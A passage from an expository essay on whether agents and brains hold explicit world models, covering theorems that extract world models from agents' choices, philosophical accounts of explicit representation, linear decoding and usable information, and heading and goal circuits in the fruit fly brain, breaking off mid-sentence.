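For example, a pump might have to keep the water in a cellar below 10 cm. The water rises by 1 cm a minute while the pump is off and falls by 1 cm a minute while it is on. The pump turns on when its sensor registers at least 5 cm and off when it registers less. We can take R to be the combinations "off, 0 to 4 cm" and "on, 5 to 9 cm". An observer can then say that the running pump believes the water is 5 to 9 cm deep. A person with that belief would expect 4 to 8 cm a minute later and, on learning that the sensor still registered at least 5 cm, would narrow this to 5 to 8 cm. The pump's new "belief" is again 5 to 9 cm. This is vaguer than the person's belief but consistent with it, and Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget details.

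The pump's state tracks the water, but the rule that water rises by a centimetre a minute appears only in the observer's reasoning, and no part of the pump corresponds to it. In this theorem, the "model" is the environment's dynamics, which the observer assumes to make sense of the pump. The observer also chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and which set R to use, and different choices lead to different beliefs.

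Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop as an extreme case. It has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. They contrast it with a detective who interviews witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would follow the progress of the case. Both satisfy the theorem, but they differ in how much their attributed beliefs depend on their state. Virgo and colleagues leave measuring this dependence to future work.

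Seth and colleagues' distinction between being a model and having one applies to the doorstop and the pump as well as to Watt's governor. They also suggest a practical test, in which we are justified in saying that a system has a model if doing so leads to testable predictions that we would not otherwise have made. The idea that Baerends's wasp kept a record of her nest does well on this test, because it led to the prediction that changing the nest's contents would change how much food she brought later. Saying that the pump has beliefs, however, leads to no predictions that we couldn't already make from its wiring diagram.

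The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, makes this distinction easy to lose. It applies to anything that persists and has a boundary of a certain kind: given the state of the boundary, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. Something that persists spends most of its time in states that are typical of it. The principle describes this as a tendency towards low *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a state's probability. It then adds a term:

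F(μ, b) = D(q ‖ p) − log p(μ, b)

F is the free energy, μ is the state of the inside and b is the state of the boundary. The theorist associates each inside state with a distribution q over states of the outside. D measures how far q is from p, the actual distribution of outside states given the boundary, and is zero when they match. If the theorist chooses the association so that q matches p, F equals the surprisal. We can then describe the object as reducing F, as a statistician does when fitting an estimate to evidence, but introducing q does not change how the object moves.

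Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025), who are proponents of the free energy principle, write in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* that an object can conform to the principle without literally performing inference. They call the inferential description "a useful explanatory fiction" and apply it to any particle, person or population with a suitable boundary. Words such as "inference" and "generative model" become ambiguous when they also describe a brain that may really compute predictions. Richens and colleagues quote a 2013 remark by Friston that an agent doesn't have a model of its world but is one. On the free energy principle alone, that would be just as true of a particle.

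### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a more capable agent, one that can pursue many different goals, and by looking for a fuller world model, one that gives the probability of each next state for any state and action. They assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. They also assume that its environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change.

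The goals are ordered lists of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal can also offer alternatives, so that completing any one of several lists is enough. The *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest list. The *failure rate* δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

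If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The bound has to hold for every goal up to depth n, though the proof uses only a small subset of them.

The method for extracting the model consists of either-or questions. Imagine a robot and a door that sticks. Pushing the door opens it with probability p, which the experimenter wants to find out. The robot has to push the door ten times, coming back to it after each attempt, but first it must press a red or a green button. If it presses red, it succeeds only if the door opens at most k times out of ten. If it presses green, the door must open more than k times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is press the button for the likelier result. If p is 0.7, the probabilities are:

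| k | Red: at most k openings | Green: more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

As the experimenter raises k from zero, a perfect robot presses green up to k = 6 and switches to red at k = 7. Dividing 7 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.7 for p. The experimenter learns p only from the robot's choices of button, without seeing the door move. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

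An imperfect robot makes the switching point less certain. With δ = 0.5, it may press the worse button as long as that button has at least half the better one's chance of success. In the example, it could then switch anywhere from 6 to 8, but no further away. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent with p = 0.5 and n = 101, the right-hand side is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. Each attempt uses two subgoals and the button uses one, so a depth of 101 means fifty attempts. The bound rises to 0.10 if δ is 0.5 and to about 0.22 if δ is 0.9. For any δ below 1, a large enough depth makes the bound as small as one likes. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode a very accurate model if its failure rate stays below some fixed limit however long the goals become.

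Rare events are an exception. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the bound for a perfect agent at the same depth is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so the agent could treat the door as permanently shut.

The result also depends on planning ahead. Richens and colleagues consider *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that their next action must achieve. They prove that the choices of even a perfect myopic agent put no limits on the individual transition probabilities. To open a door with a single action, a robot needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not whether pushing works nine times in ten or once in fifty.

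No real agent is likely to satisfy the failure bound for every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with twenty states and five actions. They trained the agents on records of random movement, and agents with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The average error in the extracted model was still low, and it fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents handled deeper goals. This suggests that the method does not depend on the theorem's strictest assumption, at least in an environment this small.

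Richens and colleagues present the theorem partly as a reply to Brooks, and conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. The theorem rules out a general agent whose choices carry no information about how its world works. But Brooks's claim was mainly about descriptions that a robot's other parts could use, and the theorem does not require an agent to have any. His can-collecting robot is not a counterexample to the theorem, because nobody could give it a new goal.

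### Chance, hidden states and changing worlds

The theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random and can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. A weaker version of the result still holds when the agent can act at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because a robot that chose its button by tossing a fair coin would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing about the door. For a perfect agent with p = 0.5 and fifty attempts, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for the original theorem.

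Cifuentes also simplifies the questions by giving each goal only two alternatives, instead of listing every order in which the openings could occur. For example, the agent can bet either that the door will open on the next push or that it will stay shut for the next three. An agent that prefers the first bet reveals that p is at least (1 − p)³. An experimenter can narrow p down by varying the lengths of the two runs.

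The proof still works if every state of the environment looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door often enough, and random movement is optimal. The agent shows knowledge only in its first choice, when it presses the button, and it can achieve the goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of to the real states, the agent could be optimal without knowing the probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the proof.

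This makes the original theorem look less like a result about navigation. The questions test whether an agent can judge the odds of events it cannot control. An agent that could answer them all would have the information needed to plan efficient routes, even if it had never planned one.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent that can robustly solve a decision task when the environment shifts in many different ways must have learned a causal model of that environment. Suppose a warning light and a motor are always on together. A robot can predict both perfectly without knowing whether the motor powers the light or the light's circuit starts the motor. The robot needs to know which is true only if somebody cuts a wire. Richens and colleagues use an example of this form to show that coping with new environments takes strictly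 more knowledge than coping with new goals in the same environment.

Two papers from 2026 address these results more directly. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent satisfies the assumption about failure rates. They prove that for an imperfect agent that acts only on its present state and goal, no failure rate below 1 covers goals of every depth. The proof does not cover agents that remember their past, which the original theorem allows, but it supports their view that real agents know some parts of their world well and others badly. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it. For a perfect agent and fifty attempts, their bound on the error is about 0.01. Their certificate requires the examiner to compare the agent's choices with the true probability, so it checks a model in a world that the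 examiner already understands.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent's memory rather than its choices. The agent may be in any of several environments and is not told which. Suppose that two valleys contain identical forks in the road, but the left bridge is down in one and the right bridge in the other. A traveller who does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive at the fork with different memories in each valley. For a perfect traveller, the possible memories in the two valleys do not overlap, and the less perfect the traveller, the more they can overlap.

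That claim is about something inside the agent, which makes it more useful for the criterion than a claim about choices. But the traveller could meet the requirement by remembering the single word "left". Yamin and colleagues state explicitly that the separation of memories does not imply a model of how the environment works. To derive one, they also assume that the memory contains enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a whole family of further goals. This is much the same condition as the varied problems in Wentworth's theorem, and in both cases the conclusion that a model is present depends mostly on it.

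### A model encoded and a model used

Richens and colleagues say clearly that they prove a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. A policy can encode a model that the agent cannot use. Suppose someone memorises which button to press for each value of k, without ever having seen the door. An experimenter could work out from ten of these answers that the door opens about seven times in ten. The person has never calculated that figure, and could not use it to work out that ten openings would take about fourteen pushes.

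Information that an outsider can recover is therefore not necessarily explicit for the system, because recovering it may take a lot of computation. An environment with twenty states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. At fifty questions each, the simplest version of the procedure takes 100,000 questions, and the experimenter must also find the switching points and do the division. An agent that could ask itself the questions would have some access to the answers, though only through considerable computation, and the theorem does not require an agent to have that ability.

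The results support a weaker form of the claim that intelligence requires a model. Coelho Mollo identifies intelligent behaviour partly by its generality and goal-directedness. If an agent has enough of both, over long enough sequences of subgoals, its choices must contain accurate information about what its actions lead to. That information may be entirely implicit by the definitions used here. The theorem also can't yet be applied to most animals, because nobody has shown that a spider or a rat could meet the failure bound on goals of any great depth.

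Engineers who build agents from language models run into the same gap. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as showing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, then describes training a language model to simulate the environments such agents work in. Current agents may not be general enough for the theorem to apply, but even if they did encode a world model, it might not be one that anybody could run. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current agents as implicit and fragmented. Pieces of them are spread across prompts, network weights, stored documents, tools and the code that connects these parts, which makes them hard to inspect or update. SimuRA, one system it mentions, instead tries out candidate actions in a world model based on a language model before it acts. SimuRA can read the predicted result of an action directly, so nobody has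 to reconstruct it from the system's choices.

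## What makes information explicit

Researchers mean different things by "explicit", so they differ on how to classify the many cases between a prediction that SimuRA can read directly and a probability implicit in an agent's choices. Some philosophers look for a stored item with the right content, while others ask how much work it takes to retrieve the information. Neuroscientists usually fit a simple decoder to brain activity and see what information it can recover.

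Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up. A household robot stores the position of each switch but has no entry for the lamp. The two records together are enough to determine whether the lamp is on, but it is less clear whether the robot holds that fact explicitly.

### A stored item with the right content

In his 1982 essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, Dennett proposed that a system represents information explicitly if and only if it has a physical object with that meaning, such as a formula or string of symbols, in the right functional place, and a mechanism for reading it. By this standard, the robot explicitly represents the two switches but not the lamp. It would also explicitly represent the lamp if an entry that reads "lamp on" were added.

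Dennett called information *implicit* if it follows logically from information stored explicitly. For example, in Spitzer's (2016) *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up. The information about the lamp is implicit in the same way, provided the robot also has a record of how the switches work.

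Dennett used a third word, *tacit*, for what is built into the way a system operates. A pocket calculator answers 4 to 2 + 2 without looking anything up, because its circuits conform to arithmetic. If it looked up its answers in a table, it would represent them explicitly. The philosopher Robert Cummins similarly distinguishes representing a rule from merely executing it. Many other writers use "implicit" for both what Dennett called implicit and what he called tacit.

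Spitzer argues that tacit representations are real representations. She uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's test, under which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. A calculator's circuits carry information about how to add, and their designers gave them that function. Spitzer also sees a tacit representation of how to find a mate in the machinery that leads a female cricket to a male's song. A tube in the cricket's body transmits songs of the right frequency, and each burst of song makes her turn and walk a little further, so she doesn't need to plot a route. But by the same reasoning a thermostat tacitly represents how to keep a room warm, and tacit representation is therefore too common to distinguish intelligent behaviour from other behaviour.

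The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stricter view than Dennett's. He thought that information is explicit only if a symbol's internal structure encodes it, and that a thought can cause behaviour only if the brain contains such a symbol. Steiner (2005) objects in *Mental Explicitness* that brains don't seem to store information so neatly. Neuroscientists reject the idea that each thing a person can think about has its own neuron, or its own fixed group of neurons used for nothing else. The strengths of the connections between neurons also shape behaviour, but a single connection may help to store many things.

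Dennett's looser definition avoids this objection but doesn't account for how much work it takes to read the information. Suppose the robot's memory did have an entry for the lamp, but in a cipher that took the robot an hour to decode. The information would be explicit by Dennett's definition, because the memory would contain an object with the right meaning and the robot would have a mechanism for reading it. In practice, though, the robot could get the information faster by going to look at the lamp.

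### The work needed to read it

In 1990, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that explicitness has more to do with how quickly a system can use information than with what is structurally present. He proposed measuring how explicitly a representation encodes information, for a given creature, by how much computation the creature needs to extract it.

The numeral 5 and "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but most people recognise the numeral at once and have to work out the root. "The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is also 5, but takes much more work to figure out. The three expressions therefore represent the same information less and less explicitly.

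Learning can make information more explicit without changing the expression that contains it. For someone who has memorised the powers of 5 up to the seventeenth, the information is almost as explicit in the long expression as in the numeral, because they can retrieve the answer instead of calculating it. The form of the information also matters, since people can take in a shape at a glance from a drawing but may have to reconstruct it laboriously from a description.

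By Kirsh's measure, the lamp's state is nearly explicit for a robot that only has to compare two entries, but much less explicit for one that must first search a long manual to learn how the switches work.

Information can be expressed in words without being explicit. For example, "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence meaning that police officers monitored by other officers also monitor officers. Few readers can extract that meaning from the words without help.

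Kirsh also proposed a stricter test, which requires that a system can read explicit information in constant time, meaning roughly that the time does not grow with the size of the task. Longer sentences usually take longer to understand, and Robert Hadley objected in 1995 that the test would exclude virtually all sentences of natural language. This is a problem for the test because a plain written sentence is what most people think of as explicit information. Hadley also denied that the ordinary use of "explicit" and "implicit" was as confused as Kirsh thought, and offered definitions intended to preserve most of it. His objection has little effect on the graded measure, however. "The lamp is on" takes a little computation to understand, so it is slightly less than fully explicit, but it is more explicit than a riddle with the same answer.

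Andy Clark added a second dimension, the variety of ways in which a system can use the information. Similarly, the blogger tsvibt (2023) ties explicitness to how readily a mind can combine something with its other contents. A mathematical expression is far from explicit for someone who can define every term in it but can't draw any conclusions from it.

Steiner thinks that definitions based on access confuse how a system can use a representation with what the representation itself is like. In one kind of counterexample, a specialised part of the visual system may contain a state that affects its processing but that the rest of the brain can't use. Steiner would call this state explicit, although it fails the test of varied use. In the other kind, a person can recall her address almost at once, so it counts as explicit by the test of access even while she is thinking about something else.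 Steiner wants to distinguish accessible information from information that is active now.

He proposes instead that information is explicit in a system at a given time if the occurrence of a distinct physical structure at that time has the function of carrying that information. Distinct structures can overlap in space, so two active patterns may share many neurons as long as their neurons are not exactly the same. Connection strengths that store many things at once do not qualify, so the address becomes explicit only when she recalls it.

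Steiner's definition suits brains better than Fodor's does, and it is a useful reminder to specify a time. But like Dennett's, it leaves out how hard the information is to access. The enciphered entry for the lamp counts as explicit however long it takes to read, because it is a distinct structure with the function of carrying the information. The proposed criterion of intelligence concerns representations that a system can read and reason with, so it needs some measure of access. *Explicitness With Psychological Ground* (Martínez and Ezquerro, 1998) takes a middle position, keeping a requirement about structure but treating explicitness as a matter of degree. The criterion should likewise require a state that carries the information, and then measure how much work it takes to use that information.

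### What a linear decoder can recover

It is hard to measure how much computation a brain performs to extract a piece of information. Neuroscientists instead record the activity of many neurons or small brain regions and train a decoder to infer something about the world from it. The most common kind of decoder is linear. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

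Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain why researchers call information explicit if a linear decoder can recover it. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a single neuron can do something similar with the signals it receives, so a neuron further along could read the information directly. The signals leaving the eye differ between any two photographs, and in that sense they contain the information that one shows a cat and the other a dog. But the patterns for cats and dogs are so tangled that no weighted sum separates them.

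If researchers train and test the decoder on the same two photographs, success shows only that the photographs produce different patterns of activity. Researchers can show that the activity distinguishes cats from dogs in general only if the decoder also works on animals it was not trained on.

The lamp gives a simple example of information that is present but not linearly decodable. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the corresponding switch is up and 0 when it is down:

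| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | off (0) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | on (1) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | on (1) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | off (0) |

Logicians call this pattern *exclusive or*. A linear decoder would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b such that w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive exactly when the lamp is on. The two cases with the lamp on require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two cases with it off require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights and constant works. A linear decoder can get at most three of the four cases right.

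Now suppose that the robot has a third unit, which is active only when both switches are up. Its value is x₁x₂, and the lamp's state becomes a weighted sum:

lamp = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The third unit depends entirely on the other two, so it adds no information about the world, but it makes the lamp's state explicit for a linear reader. Whether the state is explicit also depends on which switch settings occur. If both switches were never up at once, a linear reader could get the lamp's state from x₁ + x₂ alone.

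But a linear decoder is only one possible reader. A neuron that fires most when its total input is 1, and less when the total is 0 or 2, could read the lamp's state from the two switches in one step, without the third unit. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) argues more generally that individual neurons already compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, so researchers should find out by experiment how complex the brain's codes are rather than assume that explicit codes must be linear.

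Linear decoders often perform well. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes a comparison of linear and nonlinear decoders used to identify experimental trials from recordings of different brain regions. When the decoders could use only three dimensions of the activity, the linear ones did slightly better, probably because the more complex ones overfitted the data. This makes linear readout plausible for signals that regions regularly exchange, though it doesn't establish that the brain reads them that way.

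### Usable information

The choice of a linear reader is a special case of a more general idea. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a signal provides to a reader with limited abilities. Let X be the signal, Y the thing the reader wants to know and V the set of predictive models that the reader can use. The usable information is then

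I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the average surprise when the best model in V predicts Y without seeing X, where surprise is −log of the probability the model gives to the true answer. H_V(Y | X) is the average surprise when the best model in V can see X. The difference measures how much seeing X helps models in V predict Y.

If V contains every possible model, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. That measure doesn't account for the computation needed to extract the information. An army's encrypted messages contain a great deal of Shannon information about its plans, but hardly any that the enemy can use without breaking the code. Decrypting the messages greatly increases the usable information without changing the Shannon information.

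The extra unit in the lamp example has the same effect. If all four switch positions are equally common, the two switches provide one bit of Shannon information about the lamp, which is all there is to know. Xu and colleagues prove that, for readers limited to linear regression, usable information is proportional to R², the share of the variation that the best linear prediction explains. The best prediction from x₁ and x₂ alone is always one half, so R² is 0, but adding x₁x₂ makes the prediction perfect and raises R² to 1. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that a feature computed from existing data adds no Shannon information and can only make what is there more usable.

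Kirsh measures how much computation a creature needs to extract a given piece of information. Xu and colleagues instead fix a limit on computation and measure how much information can be extracted within it. Either measure can be applied only after specifying the reader, the system that extracts the information.

Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. Many functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so a computationally limited reader can predict the output from the input but not the input from the output. An agent might therefore easily predict the result of any given action but struggle to find an action that produces the result it wants.

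The definition assumes that the reader uses the best model in V, however hard that model is to find. A signal can therefore contain plenty of linearly usable information even if a linear reader with badly chosen weights extracts none of it.

### Whose decoder counts

An experimenter sets the decoder's weights by training it on many examples labeled with the right answers. The brain may contain nothing that uses those weights, or any others that would recover the same information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) raised this objection to treating successful decoding as evidence of what the brain represents. *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* (2013) describes decoding algorithms as "existence proofs", which show that the information can be retrieved but not that any part of the brain retrieves it that way.

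Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that most decoders run in the wrong direction to be models of the brain. They go from brain activity back to the picture that caused it, whereas the brain goes from that activity to an action. A decoder's weights can also mislead, because it may give a large weight to a measurement that contains only noise if subtracting it cancels the same noise in a more informative measurement.

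*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates several questions that people tend to conflate when they use the word "represents": whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that other parts of the system could use, and whether they actually use it. For example, a linear decoder might be able to recover the texture of a maze's walls from the brain activity of a rat looking for food. The format is usable, but the information doesn't help the rat find the food, although it would become useful if the rat wanted to climb out. A state could even be both useful and usable without affecting behaviour.

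Baker and colleagues also describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. At first, the person reaches to the left for objects on the right, though their brain activity carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's. A decoder trained on that activity would learn to correct for the flip and report the correct side, even while the person reaches to the wrong one. The decoder's success therefore doesn't show what the person will do or what their visual system is getting wrong.

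To find the system's own reader, researchers have to study the state's effects. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) likewise treats decoding as insufficient to show that a region represents something, and requires evidence about how the information affects other regions and behaviour. The most direct evidence comes from an intervention. If an experimenter changed the entry for the first switch in the robot's memory from "up" to "down", and the robot then behaved as if the lamp had changed too, something in the robot must be using that entry to work out the state of the lamp. If the robot's behaviour stayed the same, we would learn little from a decoder's success about how the robot works.

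### Explicit to which process

When the proposed criterion calls a representation explicit, it must therefore also specify the process that reads it. The angle of the arms on Watt's governor is explicit only to the valve linkage, whereas a navigation unit's road map is explicit both to the program that finds routes and to the one that draws the screen. If the criterion doesn't specify the process, it treats these two cases alike. Clark's second dimension separates them, much as Sterelny's idea of decoupling would.

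Explicitness has degrees, so a criterion based on it can't draw a sharp line between intelligent and merely adaptive behaviour unless we also decide how much computation a process may use to read the information. None of the definitions sets that limit. Requiring that the process read the information in a single step would not help, because the governor would meet that requirement. The lack of a sharp line is less serious because Coelho Mollo's generality and flexibility also come in degrees. Still, two people could agree on every fact about a wasp's brain and disagree about whether the wasp's record of its nest is explicit enough.

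A system can also make information explicit as needed. If someone asks the robot about the lamp, it can compare the two entries and write down the answer. People do this constantly, and nobody could store every consequence of what they know. Kirsh therefore wanted psychologists to trace how stored information reaches a form that a person can use immediately. The ability to produce the right information on demand may be better evidence of intelligence than how much information a system already stores explicitly. People can do this for many kinds of questions, whereas a calculator can do it only for sums.

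A representation can also be explicit without being a world model. *High accuracy decoding of dynamical motion from a large retinal population* (2014) reports that a linear decoder can recover the position of a moving object from the retina, and calls the retina's representation of that position explicit. But a representation of position is only a state representation. Conversely, the world model that Richens and colleagues extracted from their agents' choices was not necessarily explicit to the agents.

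A system can run a model forward even if only part of the model is explicit. Kelvin's tide predictor contained the rule for combining oscillations only in the arrangement of its pulleys, but anyone could read the height it predicted. Similarly, an agent that plans with a model has to read the predicted outcome of each action, but the rules that produce the outcome can be as tacit as a calculator's arithmetic. The advantage of explicit rules is that a system can change them one at a time. A navigation unit can remove a closed bridge from its map after a single traffic report, but a calculator would need new circuits to give a different answer to 2 + 2.

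## Map-like states in brains and artificial networks

A navigation system can find a route around a closed bridge because the roads on its map connect in the same way as the real roads. Philosophers call a state like this map a *structural representation* because the relations among its parts mirror those among the things it stands for. The fruit fly's brain contains a good candidate, and AI researchers have found other candidates in networks trained only to predict sequences.

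### What a map adds to a detector

Map-like states are usually contrasted with *detectors*. Artiga (2026) describes a detector as a mechanism that responds to a very specific stimulus and causes a particular downstream effect. The light beam between Herbert's fingers was part of a detector, because interrupting it closed the hand. Liberal theories count detectors as representations, which many philosophers think makes the term too easy to apply.

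In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls an internal state a representation should be able to say what it does in the system that makes it function as one, beyond causing things. The firing pin of a gun moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and it sets off the cartridge, but nobody needs to say that it represents the trigger. Ramsey thought that detectors in the brain had no better claim to be representations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's later remark that the word "representation" now covers anything causally relevant to processing, which Ramsey called "an utterly vacuous outlook".

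Maps seem to meet the challenge. Suppose that *f* pairs each part of a map with something in the world. The map mirrors the world if

R′(a, b) holds exactly when R(f(a), f(b)) holds

On a street map, R′ could be "joined by a line" and R "joined by a road". This condition is too weak, because with enough freedom in choosing the relations, any ten pebbles resemble any ten towns. The system must also use the resemblance. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which a person can use to find a street or to soak up spilled milk. The arrangement of the streets matters only for the first use. It would matter just as much to someone who always held the map the wrong way round and so consistently got lost.

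Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, claim that resemblance causally contributes to the success of a system that relies on a map. They call resemblance the "fuel of success" and explain its causal role in terms of interventions. If we redraw one street wrongly, a traveller who depends on the map should go wrong there, whereas changing the colour of the ink should make no difference. They argue that this causal role distinguishes structural representations from mere detectors.

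Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, denies this difference between structural representations and detectors. The most demanding account of structural representations, which is also Gładziejewski's, requires a state to resemble its target, guide action, be usable when the target is absent and allow the system to detect its own errors. Facchin argues that some detectors meet all four conditions and concludes that, since detectors only pass causes along, structural representations must do the same.

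The resemblance is easy to find. The bends of a thermostat's strip follow the same order as the temperatures that cause them, and the arms of Watt's governor rise higher as the engine runs faster. But we could also reverse Facchin's argument and conclude that any detectors that meet all four conditions represent something. The disagreement then depends on how sure we are that no detector represents anything.

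The proposed criterion of intelligence can be applied without settling this question, because it depends on whether a system has processes that use the relations within a state, as a traveller uses the relations between streets. Researchers have been able to look for those processes cell by cell in the fly.

### A ring that follows the fly's heading

In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a fly's head still while the fly walked on a ball floating on air. A screen around the fly showed a bright vertical stripe. When the fly turned on the ball, the stripe moved the opposite way, as a distant landmark would. As the fly walked, a microscope recorded calcium levels in its brain, which rise when neurons are active.

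In the fly brain, the branches of one population of neurons fill a ring-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body, with each neuron taking one wedge. Recordings from these neurons showed a single bump of activity that moved round the ring like a compass needle as the fly turned. The bump's position when a stripe was straight ahead differed from fly to fly, so the ring was not a fixed picture of what the eyes saw. A picture of a scene with several objects should also have had several active patches, but there was still one bump, about as wide as before. With two identical stripes on opposite sides there was again one bump, though it occasionally jumped, as if the fly had mistaken one stripe for the other.

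The bump also followed the fly's turning in complete darkness, although its error grew with time. When a fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes faded, but it reappeared in the right place when the fly moved again, in some cases after more than 30 seconds. When the lights were on and the stripe suddenly jumped, the bump usually moved to match it, so landmarks normally overrode the estimate from self-motion.

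Neighbouring positions on the ring correspond to neighbouring headings, and one full turn of the fly brings the bump back to where it started. The ring therefore mirrors how directions relate to one another. Its activity resembles that of a *ring attractor*, a theoretical network in which active neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit those further round, so that only one bump can persist.

Moving the bump shows that the ring at least affects behaviour, even if a sceptic could still describe it as a circle of detectors, one for each heading. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers briefly stimulated neurons that feed into the ring, making the bump jump while the fly was walking in a straight line. The fly usually turned soon afterwards, in the direction that would bring the bump back, and in 40% of trials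 the bump returned to its original position. The fly had been heading the right way before the turn, so the turn corrected an error that existed only on the ring. This is a clear case of misrepresentation, and a better example than the candle beside the thermostat.

### Adding vectors

A fly doesn't always travel in the direction it faces, because wind can carry it sideways. To keep track of where it has been, it needs its direction of travel relative to the world. In *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022) found a second bump, in a structure called the fan-shaped body, that follows this direction. They held flies in place as they flew and showed them moving dots that simulated travel forwards, backwards or sideways. The angle between the two bumps matched the angle between the simulated direction of travel and the fly's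 body.

The circuit that produces the second bump adds four vectors. Other neurons signal how much of the fly's motion is towards its front left, front right, back left and back right. Four populations of cells each carry a copy of the heading signal, shifted by 45° or 135° to one side or the other, and the motion signals make each copy stronger or weaker. Every copy has the shape of a wave, so each population stands for an arrow, with the wave's height as its length and the position of the peak as its direction. Adding two such waves gives

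A cos(x − a) + B cos(x − b) = C cos(x − c)

where C and c are the length and direction of the arrow that results from laying the first two end to end. Neurons that simply sum their inputs can therefore add vectors.

Suppose a fly faces north while the wind carries it east, and each population has a baseline strength of 1. The two arrows on its right, pointing north-east and south-east, might then have lengths of about 1.7, and the two on its left about 0.3. The northern and southern components cancel, so the sum points east. If the fly turned to face east and again drifted to its right, all four arrows would turn with it, and the sum would point south.

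When Lyu and colleagues put the measured strengths of the four populations into this calculation, it predicted the second bump's position very well with no adjustable parameters. In experiments that interfered with the populations, weakening the backward arrows brought the travel signal closer to the heading signal, while strengthening them or weakening the forward ones moved it to roughly the opposite side. When they blocked the compass cells' output, a bump remained but no longer followed the landmark.

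These experiments measured the effect of one internal signal on another, not a change in how the flies steered. They still provide useful evidence against the idea of a circle of separate detectors. The circuit works only because a shift of 45° along the structure means the same thing wherever the bump is. However, the circuit isn't a complete record of the fly's movement, since the height of the travel bump increased with speed mainly when the fly moved forwards.

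### Comparing a heading with a goal

Flies sometimes walk a long way at a fixed, seemingly arbitrary angle to a landmark such as the sun, and if something turns them off course, they turn back. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this habit to find the signal for the goal in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*. While a fly was holding its course on the ball, they suddenly moved the landmark by 90°. The heading bump also moved by about 90°. A bump in another group of neurons, the FC2 cells, stayed where it was on average, and on the trials they analysed, the fly turned back to its old course.

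They then used a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two places, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. If the position of the activity represents the goal, the two places should produce courses about 180° apart. The flies' average headings differed by 166°. Control flies, whose FC2 cells did not respond to the laser, showed no such difference. The course for a given place varied between flies, as expected if each fly's goals use the same individual frame of reference as its compass.

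The comparison takes place in 24 cells called PFL3 cells, half of which promote left turns and half right turns. In the researchers' model, the activity of one cell is
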